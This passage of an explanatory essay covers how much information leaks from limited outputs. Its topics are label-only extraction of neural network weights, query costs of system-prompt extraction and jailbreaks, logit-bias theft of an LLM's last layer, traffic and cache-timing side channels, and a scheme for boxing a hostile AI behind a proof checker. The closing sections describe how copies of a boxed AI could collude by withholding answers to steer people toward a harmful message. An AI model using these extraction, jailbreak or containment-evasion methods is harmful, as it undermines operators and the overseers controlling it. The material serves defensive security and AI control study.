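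The first two make no difference to anyone using the copy. The third means that an attacker with only labels can copy every decision but cannot learn how confident the original was.

### Finding neurons from bends in the boundary

Most weight-recovery attacks target networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then sums the results and a constant called the bias. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the total. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero.

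As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear formula, and its decision boundary is flat. Where a neuron switches, the formula changes and the boundary usually bends. An attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary and follow it until it bends.

A small network shows what the bends reveal. It has two inputs, x and y, and three neurons:

- A = max(0, −x)
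- B = max(0, −y)
- C = max(0, x + 2y − 4)

The score is 2 − A − B − C, and the network answers "yes" if this is positive. The inputs that get a "yes" form a six-sided figure. The attacker finds a point on its edge by binary search, follows the edge all the way round and records the six corners. Each neuron accounts for two of them:

| Neuron | Corners where it switches | Line through the corners |
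|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −2) and (0, 3) | x = 0 |
| B | (−2, 0) and (6, 0) | y = 0 |
| C | (−2, 3) and (8, −2) | x + 2y = 4 |

The attacker learns from the line for C that C's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and that its bias is −4 on the same scale. The signs are still unknown, because a neuron with weights −1 and −2 and a bias of 4 switches at the same line.

The attacker also has to work out which corners come from the same neuron. This is difficult with two inputs, because a line can be drawn through any two corners. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that bends along straight folds. Two folds made by the same first-layer neuron lie in one plane, while two unrelated folds almost never do. The same test works with hundreds of inputs, and two different folds are normally enough to find a first-layer neuron's weights, apart from their scale and sign.

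Testing every pair of folds is slow because a million folds make about 500 billion pairs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead roughly estimates the neuron's weights from each fold separately and groups the folds whose estimates point the same way. Grouping 2,000 folds took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the older test.

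Neurons in the second layer are harder to recognize because the surface on which each one switches bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. But once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can compute its outputs for any input. The second layer's switching surfaces are flat when measured in those outputs, so the attacker can use the same method on the second layer as on the first, and so on to the last layer. Any error in one layer carries over to the next.

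### Deciding which side is active

To finish a layer, the attacker has to determine each neuron's sign, which is the side of its switching surface where the neuron is active. The small network has eight possible combinations of signs, so the attacker could try them all. Only one combination allows output weights that make the score zero at all six corners. A layer with 256 neurons would have 2^256 combinations, which is too many to try.

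*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the Asiacrypt conference, introduced the first label-only attack. Earlier attacks needed the network's raw scores, and the researchers who developed them had described returning only labels as a defence. The 2024 attack showed that this defence could fail even for a network with a one-bit output, the only kind the attack handles. But the attack's computing time grows in proportion to n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers take about 17 million steps, and ten would take about 5 × 10^34.

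*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024; presented at Eurocrypt 2025) describes the first label-only attack whose queries and computing time grow polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a point where the neuron bends the decision boundary and moves along the boundary in each direction until a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. The first neuron affects later layers only on the side where it is active, so a switch tends to come sooner there. A single test is often wrong, so the attacker repeats it at 100 to 1,000 bends and takes a majority vote.

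Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 weights and biases. They reported recovering all the weights and biases, but not from labels alone, because the program read the boundary's direction and the neurons' switches from the network itself. The test also left out the time needed to group the bends. A later version of the paper includes a complete attack using only labels, on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers chose this network's weights instead of training it, which makes the signs much easier to find.

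The majority vote can fail on trained networks. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In most layers, a single vote was right only 52% to 57% of the time. Even combined with a second technique, the method got 43 of the 512 signs wrong. An attacker wouldn't know which 43, and would have to try reversing signs, starting with the least confident. In the last hidden layer, one of the wrong signs was the 13th most confident of 64, so the attacker might have to try both signs for 52 neurons, or 2^52 combinations.

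Two groups published a better method in September 2026. At each bend, the attacker already knows which direction the boundary faces on both sides. On the side where the neuron is inactive, that direction depends only on the other neurons. On the active side, the neuron's own weights also contribute, so the boundary tends to face closer to the direction of those weights or its opposite.

In the small network, neuron C has weights in the ratio (1, 2) and switches at the corner (−2, 3). The edge on one side of this corner faces the direction (1, 0), and the edge on the other faces (0, 1). The squared cosine between (1, 2) and these directions is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The higher value correctly suggests that C is active on the second side. The same comparison gives the wrong side at two of the network's six corners, but averaging the differences in squared cosine over each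 neuron's two corners gives the right sign for all three neurons.

Tang and colleagues used a version of this method with 200 bends per neuron and got all 512 signs right, and all 320 in a digit classifier. They assumed the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also computed the boundary's directions from the weights.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presents the other version and compares it with the majority vote on a digit classifier, giving both methods the exact earlier layers and 50 bends per neuron. Its method got 506 of 510 signs right, and the vote got 337. Its method also needs no extra queries, because the attacker has already collected the bends to find the weights.

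### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that the attack scales polynomially assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes that assumption. Some neurons in trained networks are active for almost every input and others for almost none. A neuron that never switches between active and inactive produces no bend. In the paper's experiments, the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with their depth in the network.

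A neuron that is always inactive contributes nothing, so the attacker can leave it out. But a neuron that is always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, affects every later layer. If the attacker leaves it out, the recovered network is wrong from that point on and the attacker can't continue.

The remedy works because ReLU never changes a persistent neuron's total. Suppose this total is 3x + 1 and a neuron in the next layer multiplies it by 2. The next neuron then behaves as if it received 6x + 2 directly from x. The attacker can work out this combined effect from the next neuron's bends and reproduce it without ever seeing the persistent neuron switch.

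The copy may not have the original's exact weights, and it can be wrong on inputs that turn the "persistent" neuron off. But a neuron counts as persistent only if such inputs are extremely rare, so the copy still matches the original on almost all inputs. The objection is therefore serious for an attacker who wants every weight, but less so for one who wants the same labels.

### What attackers have recovered from trained networks

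Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using only labels. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, here 5 by 5, at every position in the image. Bends caused at different positions therefore reveal the same weights, and the attacker can group those bends. LeNet-5 has 6 such grids in its first layer and 96 in its second, or 2,550 weights in all. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, and the largest error in any recovered value was about one hundred-billionth.

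That is about 46,000 queries a second. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 a minute, the same attack would take a little over two years.

Ito and colleagues attacked complete networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They trained two on handwritten digits and two on small pictures of clothing. The attack recovered every neuron except those active for at most 1% of random inputs.

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Time at 1,800 queries a minute | Label agreement |
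|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | about 110 years | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | about 110 years | 99.7% |

These figures measure agreement on random noise, so they don't show how often the copies agree with the originals on real images. The weights are stronger evidence. After rescaling, each recovered hidden neuron's weights were within 0.00001 of the true ones.

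Collecting bends took almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. The attacker measures the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend, and each measurement takes a separate binary search for nearly every one of the 784 inputs. The deeper networks needed 20 times as many queries because the researchers collected 20 times as many bends. Two depths are too few to show whether the number of queries grows exponentially with depth. None of these networks had a persistent neuron.

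All these classifiers have ten labels, but the method also works with two, as the small network above shows. A classifier with ten labels can have up to 45 boundaries, one between each pair of labels, while a yes-or-no classifier has only one. The attacker may therefore find fewer bends, and can't detect a neuron that doesn't affect the boundary.

The attacks also rely on conditions that a real service might not meet:

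- The attacker can send any numbers as inputs. They need this to make the tiny steps that locate a bend. A service that accepts only ordinary image files rounds each value to one of 256 brightness steps, which would probably hide most of the bends.
- The network calculates with high precision, usually 64 bits per number. Services often use less to save time and memory.
- The attacker knows the architecture, which includes the number of layers and their sizes.
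- The network uses ReLU or something similar. The attacks cover fully connected and convolutional networks but not the transformers behind language models, where researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial systems by other means.

Two papers from September 2026 show how to reconstruct a network without knowing its architecture in advance. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for convolutional networks, from either scores or labels. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the patch gives the size of the layer's grid of weights, and the distance between patches shows how far the grid moves at each step. Liu, Ma and colleagues correctly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, including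 a version of LeNet-5, with few additional queries.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for fully connected networks, but its attack needs raw scores. The attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer and tries to recover the next layer. If the guess is three too high, for example, the recovered weights end in three zeros. With labels alone, an attacker could try counting the separate groups of bends in each layer. Shen and colleagues know of no complete attack on a deep network that has done this.

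Both methods still require the attacker to choose arbitrary inputs, and Liu, Ma and colleagues also assume 64-bit precision. An operator therefore gains more by restricting the inputs than by hiding the architecture.

### How many answers the weights take

The 2^k bound also sets a minimum number of queries for copying weights, whatever method the attacker uses. If the weights contain S random bits, an attacker needs about S one-bit answers to have a good chance of recovering every bit of the weights.

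LeNet-5's 2,550 convolutional weights take up 81,600 bits when stored at 32 bits each, so recovering them from a one-bit output would take at least about 81,600 queries. With ten labels, each answer can carry up to 3.3 bits, which lowers the minimum to about 25,000. The attack used about 25,600 queries for each bit of the weights. The attacks on the width-16 networks used about 12,000 queries per bit with four hidden layers and 234,000 with six. Better attacks could use far fewer queries and still be above the minimum.

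Extracting a very large model this way is impractical at ordinary query rates, even at the minimum of one query per bit. A trillion weights at 8 bits each contain up to 8 trillion bits. Collecting that many at 1,000 one-bit answers a second would take 250 years. At the 25,600 queries per bit used for LeNet-5, it would take more than six million years.

The minimum is lower if the attacker can predict part of the weights or accept less precise ones. Four bits per weight would halve the time to about 125 years. An attacker with enough accounts to get a million answers a second would collect 8 trillion bits in about three months.

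The same count applies to an intruder who has broken into the company's servers and can read the weights directly instead of working them out. The weights are a file of 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Sending the file out over a connection that carries a billion bits a second taka little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the transfer takes three months, and its security team can detect the theft during that time.

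Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 to protect its models' weights. Like a one-bit output, such a cap makes a large secret slow to send. The cap is easier to combine with a useful service, because the company can still return long answers as long as the total data sent stays small compared with the weights.

A low cap on network traffic may be difficult for a popular service. If a company sends its users a terabyte of answers a day, the cap can't be lower than that, and an intruder who hid stolen data in 1% of this traffic would get the one-terabyte file of weights out in 100 days. The intruder could also compress the weights first, or use the company's own computers to train a smaller model that imitates the large one and steal that instead. A cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

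A model's size doesn't protect its behaviour from being copied either. The number of labels needed to train a substitute depends on how complicated the task is, how closely the substitute has to match the original and how much data the attacker already has. A competitor who wants a spam filter that agrees with another company's on ordinary mail might need only a few thousand labelled messages, even if the original has billions of weights.

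## A language model service that hides its scores and reasoning

Someone copying a spam filter sees only its labels, but a customer of a language model service receives whole paragraphs. The operator can't reduce these to one bit without making the service useless for most purposes, but can still hide the scores and reasoning behind them. For each token it writes, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Some services have shown customers the probabilities, the reasoning or both, while others show only the final text.

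### What the extra signals are worth to an attacker

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the service shows. They studied three attacks. The first extracts a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a user's messages. The second, jailbreaking, gets a model to produce content it should refuse. The third recovers text that a model had been trained to forget.

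The experiments used seven models from 2024 and 2025, five of them to test system prompt extraction. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with scores, the answer with reasoning, or all three. The attacker started with one of 20 handwritten requests and kept rewriting it based on the replies, for up to 2,000 queries. The attack succeeded if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the real system prompt.

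Across the three tasks, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw scores, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning. These figures are rough. The paper puts the combined effect of scores and reasoning at about tenfold in one place and reports a ten- to hundredfold drop for jailbreaks in another.

The extra signals helped only attackers who used them. Kaneko and Baldwin also tried an attack that repeatedly paraphrased the original request without using the replies. It needed far more queries, and showing scores made no difference.

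Operators can also reduce leakage by making the model's choice of words less random. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, this raised the number of queries an attacker needed for all three tasks, but it also makes a model's answers more repetitive.

### Checking the formula

Kaneko and Baldwin explain these results with a formula. Let I be the leakage per query, the average number of bits by which one reply reduces the entropy of whatever the attacker wants to know. They prove in their first theorem that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

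A simple case shows that the formula is wrong. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a patient's record was in the training data, both answers are equally likely, and the service truthfully replies yes or no. The reply leaks one bit, so I = 1, and the attacker is certain after one query. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives log₂(1,000), or ten queries.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps show that N queries must leak at least the entropy of the secret minus an allowance for errors, and that this allowance is below log₂(1/ε). It doesn't follow that the queries must leak log₂(1/ε) bits.

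The same paper contains a version for K possible secrets that does hold, if they are equally likely:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

It follows from a result called Fano's inequality.

- Before the first query, the entropy of the secret is log₂ K bits.
- Suppose that after N replies the attacker's guess is wrong with probability at most ε. Someone who knows the guess needs at most one bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, they need at most log₂ K more bits to learn the real secret. The remaining entropy is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K.
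- The replies must have removed the rest, which is at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no reply removes more than I bits on average, the attacker needs at least that number divided by I.

Here I has to be the largest leakage possible at any stage of the attack. A password test can leak almost nothing at first and then leak a full bit once earlier replies have narrowed the candidates to two.

For the patient's record, K is 2 and the bound is slightly below zero, so it doesn't rule out success with one query. For a secret of 40 random bits, one-bit replies and ε = 0.001, the bound is 39 queries. The 2^k bound is slightly better here, at 40, but it counts every reply as a full bit. If each reply leaks at most a tenth of a bit, the new bound rises to 390. It applies only to attackers who want to be nearly certain, and sets no limit for one who is satisfied with a 1% chance of guessing the 40-bit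 secret.

Kaneko and Baldwin simplify this bound back to log₂(1/ε)/I when K is large. The simplification is valid but makes the bound much weaker. For a system prompt with 1,000 bits of unpredictable content, an attacker needs at least 998 one-bit replies under the full bound but only ten under the simplified one.

When replies are noisy, the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the error rate ε they will accept. Suppose each reply to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and so leaks only 0.029 bits. An attacker who repeats the question until one answer leads by 18 will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts, and needs about 90 queries on average. Reducing the error rate by another factor of ten takes about 28 more. The number of queries therefore grows with log(1/ε), as in the first theorem, but the theorem's figure of 343 is much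 too high.

The experiments seem to support the theory better than the proof does. For attackers who adapted to the replies, doubling the measured leakage roughly halved the number of queries on every model. But Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how much it revealed about the secret. Part of the pattern may therefore be automatic, because rarer successes mean both more queries and less leakage, whatever the service shows. The entropy of "success or failure" is only 0.011 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and 0.081 bits if one in a hundred does.

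### Rebuilding hidden scores from the top token

Hiding the scores doesn't help much if customers can work them out. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* using a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model from using a certain word.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and "Paris" has the highest score. "London" scores 6.3 lower, but the service doesn't show this. With the randomness turned off, the model always writes the token with the highest score, so "London" appears only if the attacker adds a bias of more than 6.3 to it. The attacker finds that point by binary search:

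1. A bias of 50 produces "London", so the gap is below 50.
2. Biases of 25 and 12.5 also produce "London".
3. A bias of 6.25 produces "Paris", so the gap is between 6.25 and 12.5.
4. Six more queries narrow it to between 6.25 and 6.35.

The attacker uses only one bit of each reply, whether the top token changed. Repeating the search with each other token gives all the scores relative to the score of "Paris".

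A faster method adds biases to many tokens at once. Any of them might then score highest, so each reply carries more than one bit of information. The table compares these methods with one for services that also show the probabilities of the five most likely tokens.

| What the attacker sees | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top token, one bias at a time | 10 | 7.2 |
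| Top token, many biases at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the probabilities therefore meant that the attacker needed about 15 times as many queries per score and got somewhat less precise scores. No method could have needed much fewer queries. Carlini and colleagues show, by a counting argument like the one behind the 2^k bound, that an attacker who can bias 300 tokens per query needs about three queries per score for 18 bits of precision.

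### From scores to weights

The scores reveal part of the model's weights because of how the last layer computes them. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get the scores, so all of the scores, perhaps 100,000 of them, depend on only h numbers.

An attacker can find a model's width, h, by collecting its scores for many random prompts. The first h lists of scores are linearly independent, and every later list is a weighted sum of them. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048.

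A standard matrix calculation then gives the last layer's weights, but with their columns mixed by an unknown h-by-h matrix. An attacker can't determine the exact weights from the scores alone, because the earlier layers could compensate for a different mix.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They chose the method that uses the top five probabilities because it was the cheapest and most precise.

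| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage. Without the probabilities, the attack on ada would have cost 15 times as much, which is still only about $60.

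Unlike the attacks on small image classifiers, this one recovers only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it and found no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The attack mattered mainly because it was the first to extract precise information from the weights of a deployed language model of this kind.

### What services show now

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the probabilities it displays. That blocks the method that needs fewer queries but not the binary search, which doesn't need probabilities. The researchers suggested replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop both methods and still allow some of the bias's legitimate uses.

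OpenAI has since restricted access to probabilities further. According to its guide *Using GPT-6*, customers can't request them while a model is reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. Some smaller models still provide probabilities when reasoning is turned off. OpenAI's technical reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists the bias setting, with the same range of −100 to 100, but warns that support varies by model. According to a customer who described a test in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, an earlier model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted a bias but refused to show probabilities, which are the conditions the binary search was designed for.

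In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified which number format a model uses from just 20 probabilities, all returned by a single query. They look for a constant that, when added to the logarithms of all 20 probabilities, gives numbers that a certain format can represent exactly. The older GPT-4 computes its scores with 32 bits per number, and GPT-4o uses 16.

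Services also show less reasoning than they used to. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic no longer returns the raw text, and many of its models omit even the summary by default. On its newest models, it encrypts the reasoning so that only the account that created it, or a linked one, can use it. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and hinders people who collect transcripts to train other models. Kaneko and Baldwin tested only full reasoning, so their results don't show how much a summary would help an attacker.

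Many services also run a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that the filter's block-or-allow signal alone was enough to defeat safeguards on deployed models. The paper advises operators to monitor interactions in batches as well as individually.

### Signals outside the answer

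All the counts so far assume that the attacker learns only from the official output. In 1973, Butler Lampson explained in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* why this is hard to guarantee. In his example, a customer gives private data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, it could encode the data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it uses the computer, which another program on the same machine can observe.

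The same arithmetic applies to deliberate leaks, like those Lampson's program might make, and to side channels, most of which are accidental. Suppose a service answers yes or no within one second, and the recipient can measure the delay to the nearest 10 milliseconds. There are 100 possible delays, so the delay can reveal as much as log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, beyond the one-bit answer. Each query has 200 possible outcomes instead of two. To keep the chance of guessing a 40-bit secret below one in a million, the operator could allow 20 answers if the delays were hidden, but only two if the recipient can measure them.

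The bill can be a side channel for language models too. Anthropic charges the same per token for reasoning whether or not the customer sees it, so the customer can use the charge to work out roughly how long hidden reasoning was. If the reasoning can be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 tokens long, its length can carry up to 13.3 bits of information.

### Reading a topic from encrypted traffic

Some side channels are open to people who never use the service. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) studies an observer, such as an internet provider, who sees a customer's encrypted traffic but can't decrypt it. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length. An encrypted "yes" is one byte longer than an encrypted "no", so the observer could tell which answer was sent. The operator can fix this by padding both answers to the same length.

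Longer replies are harder to disguise. Most services send them in small pieces as the model writes, so the observer sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. McDonald and Bar Or collected such sequences from 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money laundering conversations from sizes and pauses alone, and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

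For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier could find at least a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or project that every conversation it flagged would still be about money laundering even if only about one in 10,000 conversations were. They warn that this is an extrapolation, and the test was probably too small to support it. Their figures are consistent with a test of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. If it found a fifth of the money laundering conversations in real traffic, where each was outnumbered by 10,000 unrelated ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one.

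However, an observer could collect more training data, which improved the results in a separate test, or watch the same customer over many conversations.

The researchers tested three defences:

- **Random padding** adds text of random length to each piece. On one model, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means that it ranks every money laundering conversation above all the others.
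- **Batching** sends several tokens at a time. With five tokens per piece, the score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% on an unusually resistant model, and it fell much further on most others.
- **Fake pieces** sent at random moments lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

None of these removes the leak, though McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the known attacks impractical. They began notifying the providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced fixes before the paper appeared that November. Others declined or didn't reply. OpenAI now pads streamed replies by default, but customers who trust their network can turn this off to save bandwidth.

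### Delays caused by other customers

Prompt caching creates a timing leak when customers share a cache. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so a service can save its work on that beginning and reuse it to reply faster to the next prompt that starts the same way. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack on shared caches by Zheng and colleagues. The attacker sends a guess at what someone else has written and measures the delay. A fast reply suggests that the guess is right.

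The delay thus gives the attacker a yes-or-no answer about another customer's text, even if the service's reply reveals nothing about it. The attacker can also use the delay to guess the text piece by piece. Four unknown words with 1,000 candidates each have a trillion combinations. If the cache allows partial matches word by word, the attacker can test one word at a time and needs at most 4,000 guesses. A cache that saves text in larger blocks makes this harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents the attack, but the service then has to repeat work that customers could have shared.

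The time a model takes to run also varies. McDonald and Bar Or cite research by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie showing that the total delay reveals roughly how many tokens a model wrote, which can differ with the category it chose. A filter that writes a long explanation before blocking a message and a short one before allowing it would reveal its decision this way, even if it hid both the explanation and the label.

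### Releasing every answer at a fixed time

The operator can remove the information in the delay by holding every answer until a fixed time after the query arrives. If that time is one second, the operator holds an answer that is ready after 0.1 seconds for another 0.9 seconds. The recipient always sees the same delay, so the earlier example has two possible outcomes instead of 200.

The deadline has to be long enough for the slowest calculation, which can make most answers much slower. Suppose 99% of answers take 0.2 seconds and the rest take 10. The average wait without a deadline is about 0.3 seconds. With a fixed deadline, everyone waits 10 seconds. If the operator chooses a shorter deadline, some calculations won't finish in time. Returning an error for those would add a third possible outcome, so the service has to return one of the two normal answers, such as "blocked", which will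 sometimes be wrong.

As a compromise, the service can release answers at only a few set times. With releases at 0.2 and 10 seconds, the average wait stays at about 0.3 seconds, but the delay can add up to one bit to each answer. Four release times can add two bits. Random delays are less reliable, because an attacker who can repeat a query can average them out. A hundred repetitions reduce the noise by a factor of ten.

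For long replies, the equivalent is to send pieces of equal size at a constant rate. McDonald and Bar Or say this protects strongly but uses a lot of bandwidth and delays the reply, and they prefer adding fake pieces because those don't slow the reply down. The total length can still leak unless every reply is padded to the same length, which would make a one-word answer take as long to send as an essay. A one-bit output is much easier to protect because it needs only one message of fixed size, sent at a fixed time.

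Releasing answers at fixed times doesn't hide a calculation's effect on other programs that share the computer, which was one of Lampson's examples of a leak. A separate program also has to hold the answers until then, because a model that controlled the release time could use the timing to send a message. This precaution matters most if the model is hostile, as in proposals to let a hostile AI submit proofs to a checker.

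## A hostile AI that may only submit proofs to a checker

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), the attacker is the model itself, rather than a person who queries it, tampers with it or watches its traffic, as in the earlier cases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined an AI far more intelligent than all human scientists whose goal is to destroy human civilization, and asked whether people could still get useful work out of it. He proposed having it prove theorems and letting out only one bit about each attempt. He later decided the scheme doesn't work, but others have since proposed versions of it.

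### A yes that the AI can't fake

A formal proof is written so precisely that a program, called a proof checker, can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In Christiano's scheme, the AI runs on an isolated computer and sends all its output to a checker.

The checker reports only whether it received a valid proof and doesn't release the proof itself. Christiano rejected releasing valid proofs because a theorem usually has many, and the AI could choose one that also contains a message, such as a threat that frightens its readers into giving the AI more influence. The checker accepts submissions for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports at the end of it, so the AI can't send signals through the timing of the report.

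The AI also needs a reason to cooperate. Christiano suggested building one that wants people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. They press the reward button after a "yes" and the punishment button after a "no", then destroy the AI in both cases.

The checker leaves the AI less than one bit to use freely. If people asked the AI whether a theorem is provable, it could say yes or no regardless of the truth. With the checker, an AI without a valid proof gets a "no" whatever it sends. An AI that has one can still get a "no" by withholding it, but then it loses the reward. A "no" therefore doesn't show that the theorem has no proof, because the AI may have failed to find one or chosen not to submit it.

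### Getting a whole proof out

People can still obtain a complete proof by asking many questions, each answered by a fresh copy of the AI. They first ask whether there is a valid proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on. Once they know the length, they ask about the digits.

Suppose that proofs consist of 0s and 1s, and that a theorem's shortest valid proofs are 0110, 0111 and 1010. (Real proofs are far longer.)

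| Is there a valid proof that... | Answer | What people now know |
|---|---|---|
| has one digit? | no | |
| has two digits? | no | |
| has three digits? | no | |
| has four digits? | yes | it has four digits |
| has four digits and begins with 0? | yes | it begins with 0 |
| has four digits and begins with 00? | no | it begins with 01 |
| has four digits and begins with 010? | no | it begins with 011 |
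| is 0110? | yes | it is 0110 |

This takes two questions per digit, the same rate Christiano gave for long proofs. The result is the shortest proof the AI can find, or the first in numerical order if several have that length. The AI cannot influence which proof this is, as long as every copy submits a valid proof when it has one.

Suppose the AI would rather have people read 1010, because that proof contains a harmful message. The copy asked about proofs beginning with 0 would have to withhold both 0110 and 0111. People would conclude that the proof begins with 1, and the remaining copies could lead them to 1010 by answering honestly. The attack would require only one copy to accept punishment.

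The AI needs more sacrifices if there are more valid proofs. If a million proofs of the same length are scattered at random, a proof the AI prefers has competitors for roughly its first 20 digits. A copy has to withhold an answer at each digit where the preferred proof has a 1 and a competitor has a 0, which happens about ten times.

### Eighty questions for a trillion digits

Two questions per digit is too slow for long proofs. In November 2026, a mathematician used an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the proof's size as 61.6 billion bytes in the format used for checking, which is about 493 billion binary digits. At ten minutes per question, extracting it would take about 19 million years.

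Christiano estimated that a faster method would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. A binary search finds the length in 40 questions, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion. People then add random constraints, which are conditions that about half of all possible proofs meet. For example, a constraint might require certain digits to add up to an even number. With the three proofs above, it could go like this:

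1. The second and third digits must add up to an even number. This leaves 0110 and 0111.
2. The first and fourth digits must add up to an odd number. This leaves only 0111.
3. The third and fourth digits must add up to an odd number. This leaves nothing.

Copies of the AI answer "yes" when given the first two constraints and "no" when given all three. People therefore keep the first two and let one last copy send the proof itself out of the box. Only 0111 can get past the checker. People picked the constraints at random, so the AI didn't choose it.

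If there are N valid proofs, about log₂ N constraints reduce them to one or two. There are at most 2^(one trillion) proofs with a trillion binary digits, so at most about a trillion constraints are needed, and a second binary search finds the right number in another 40 questions. Sometimes two proofs remain, and the last copy can choose between them. Christiano thought a careful design could make the chance of this negligible.

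The last message is a trillion digits long, rather than one bit. Eighty yes-or-no answers allow only 2^80 transcripts, so almost all of the information leaves the box in this final step. The AI cannot choose any of the message's digits, which is what protects people from it.

For the Riemann proof, this method would take about 13 hours instead of 19 million years, but it also gives the AI more influence over the result each time a copy withholds an answer. If a few copies withhold answers so that people stop ten constraints too early, about a thousand valid proofs remain, and the last copy can choose which one to send.

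### Two later versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stricter version in a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. As Bob finds problems, she adds restrictions, such as keeping the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon and limiting its answers to a few bits. She then suggests asking it which of two policies is better, but nobody could check the answer, so the AI could use it to steer people.

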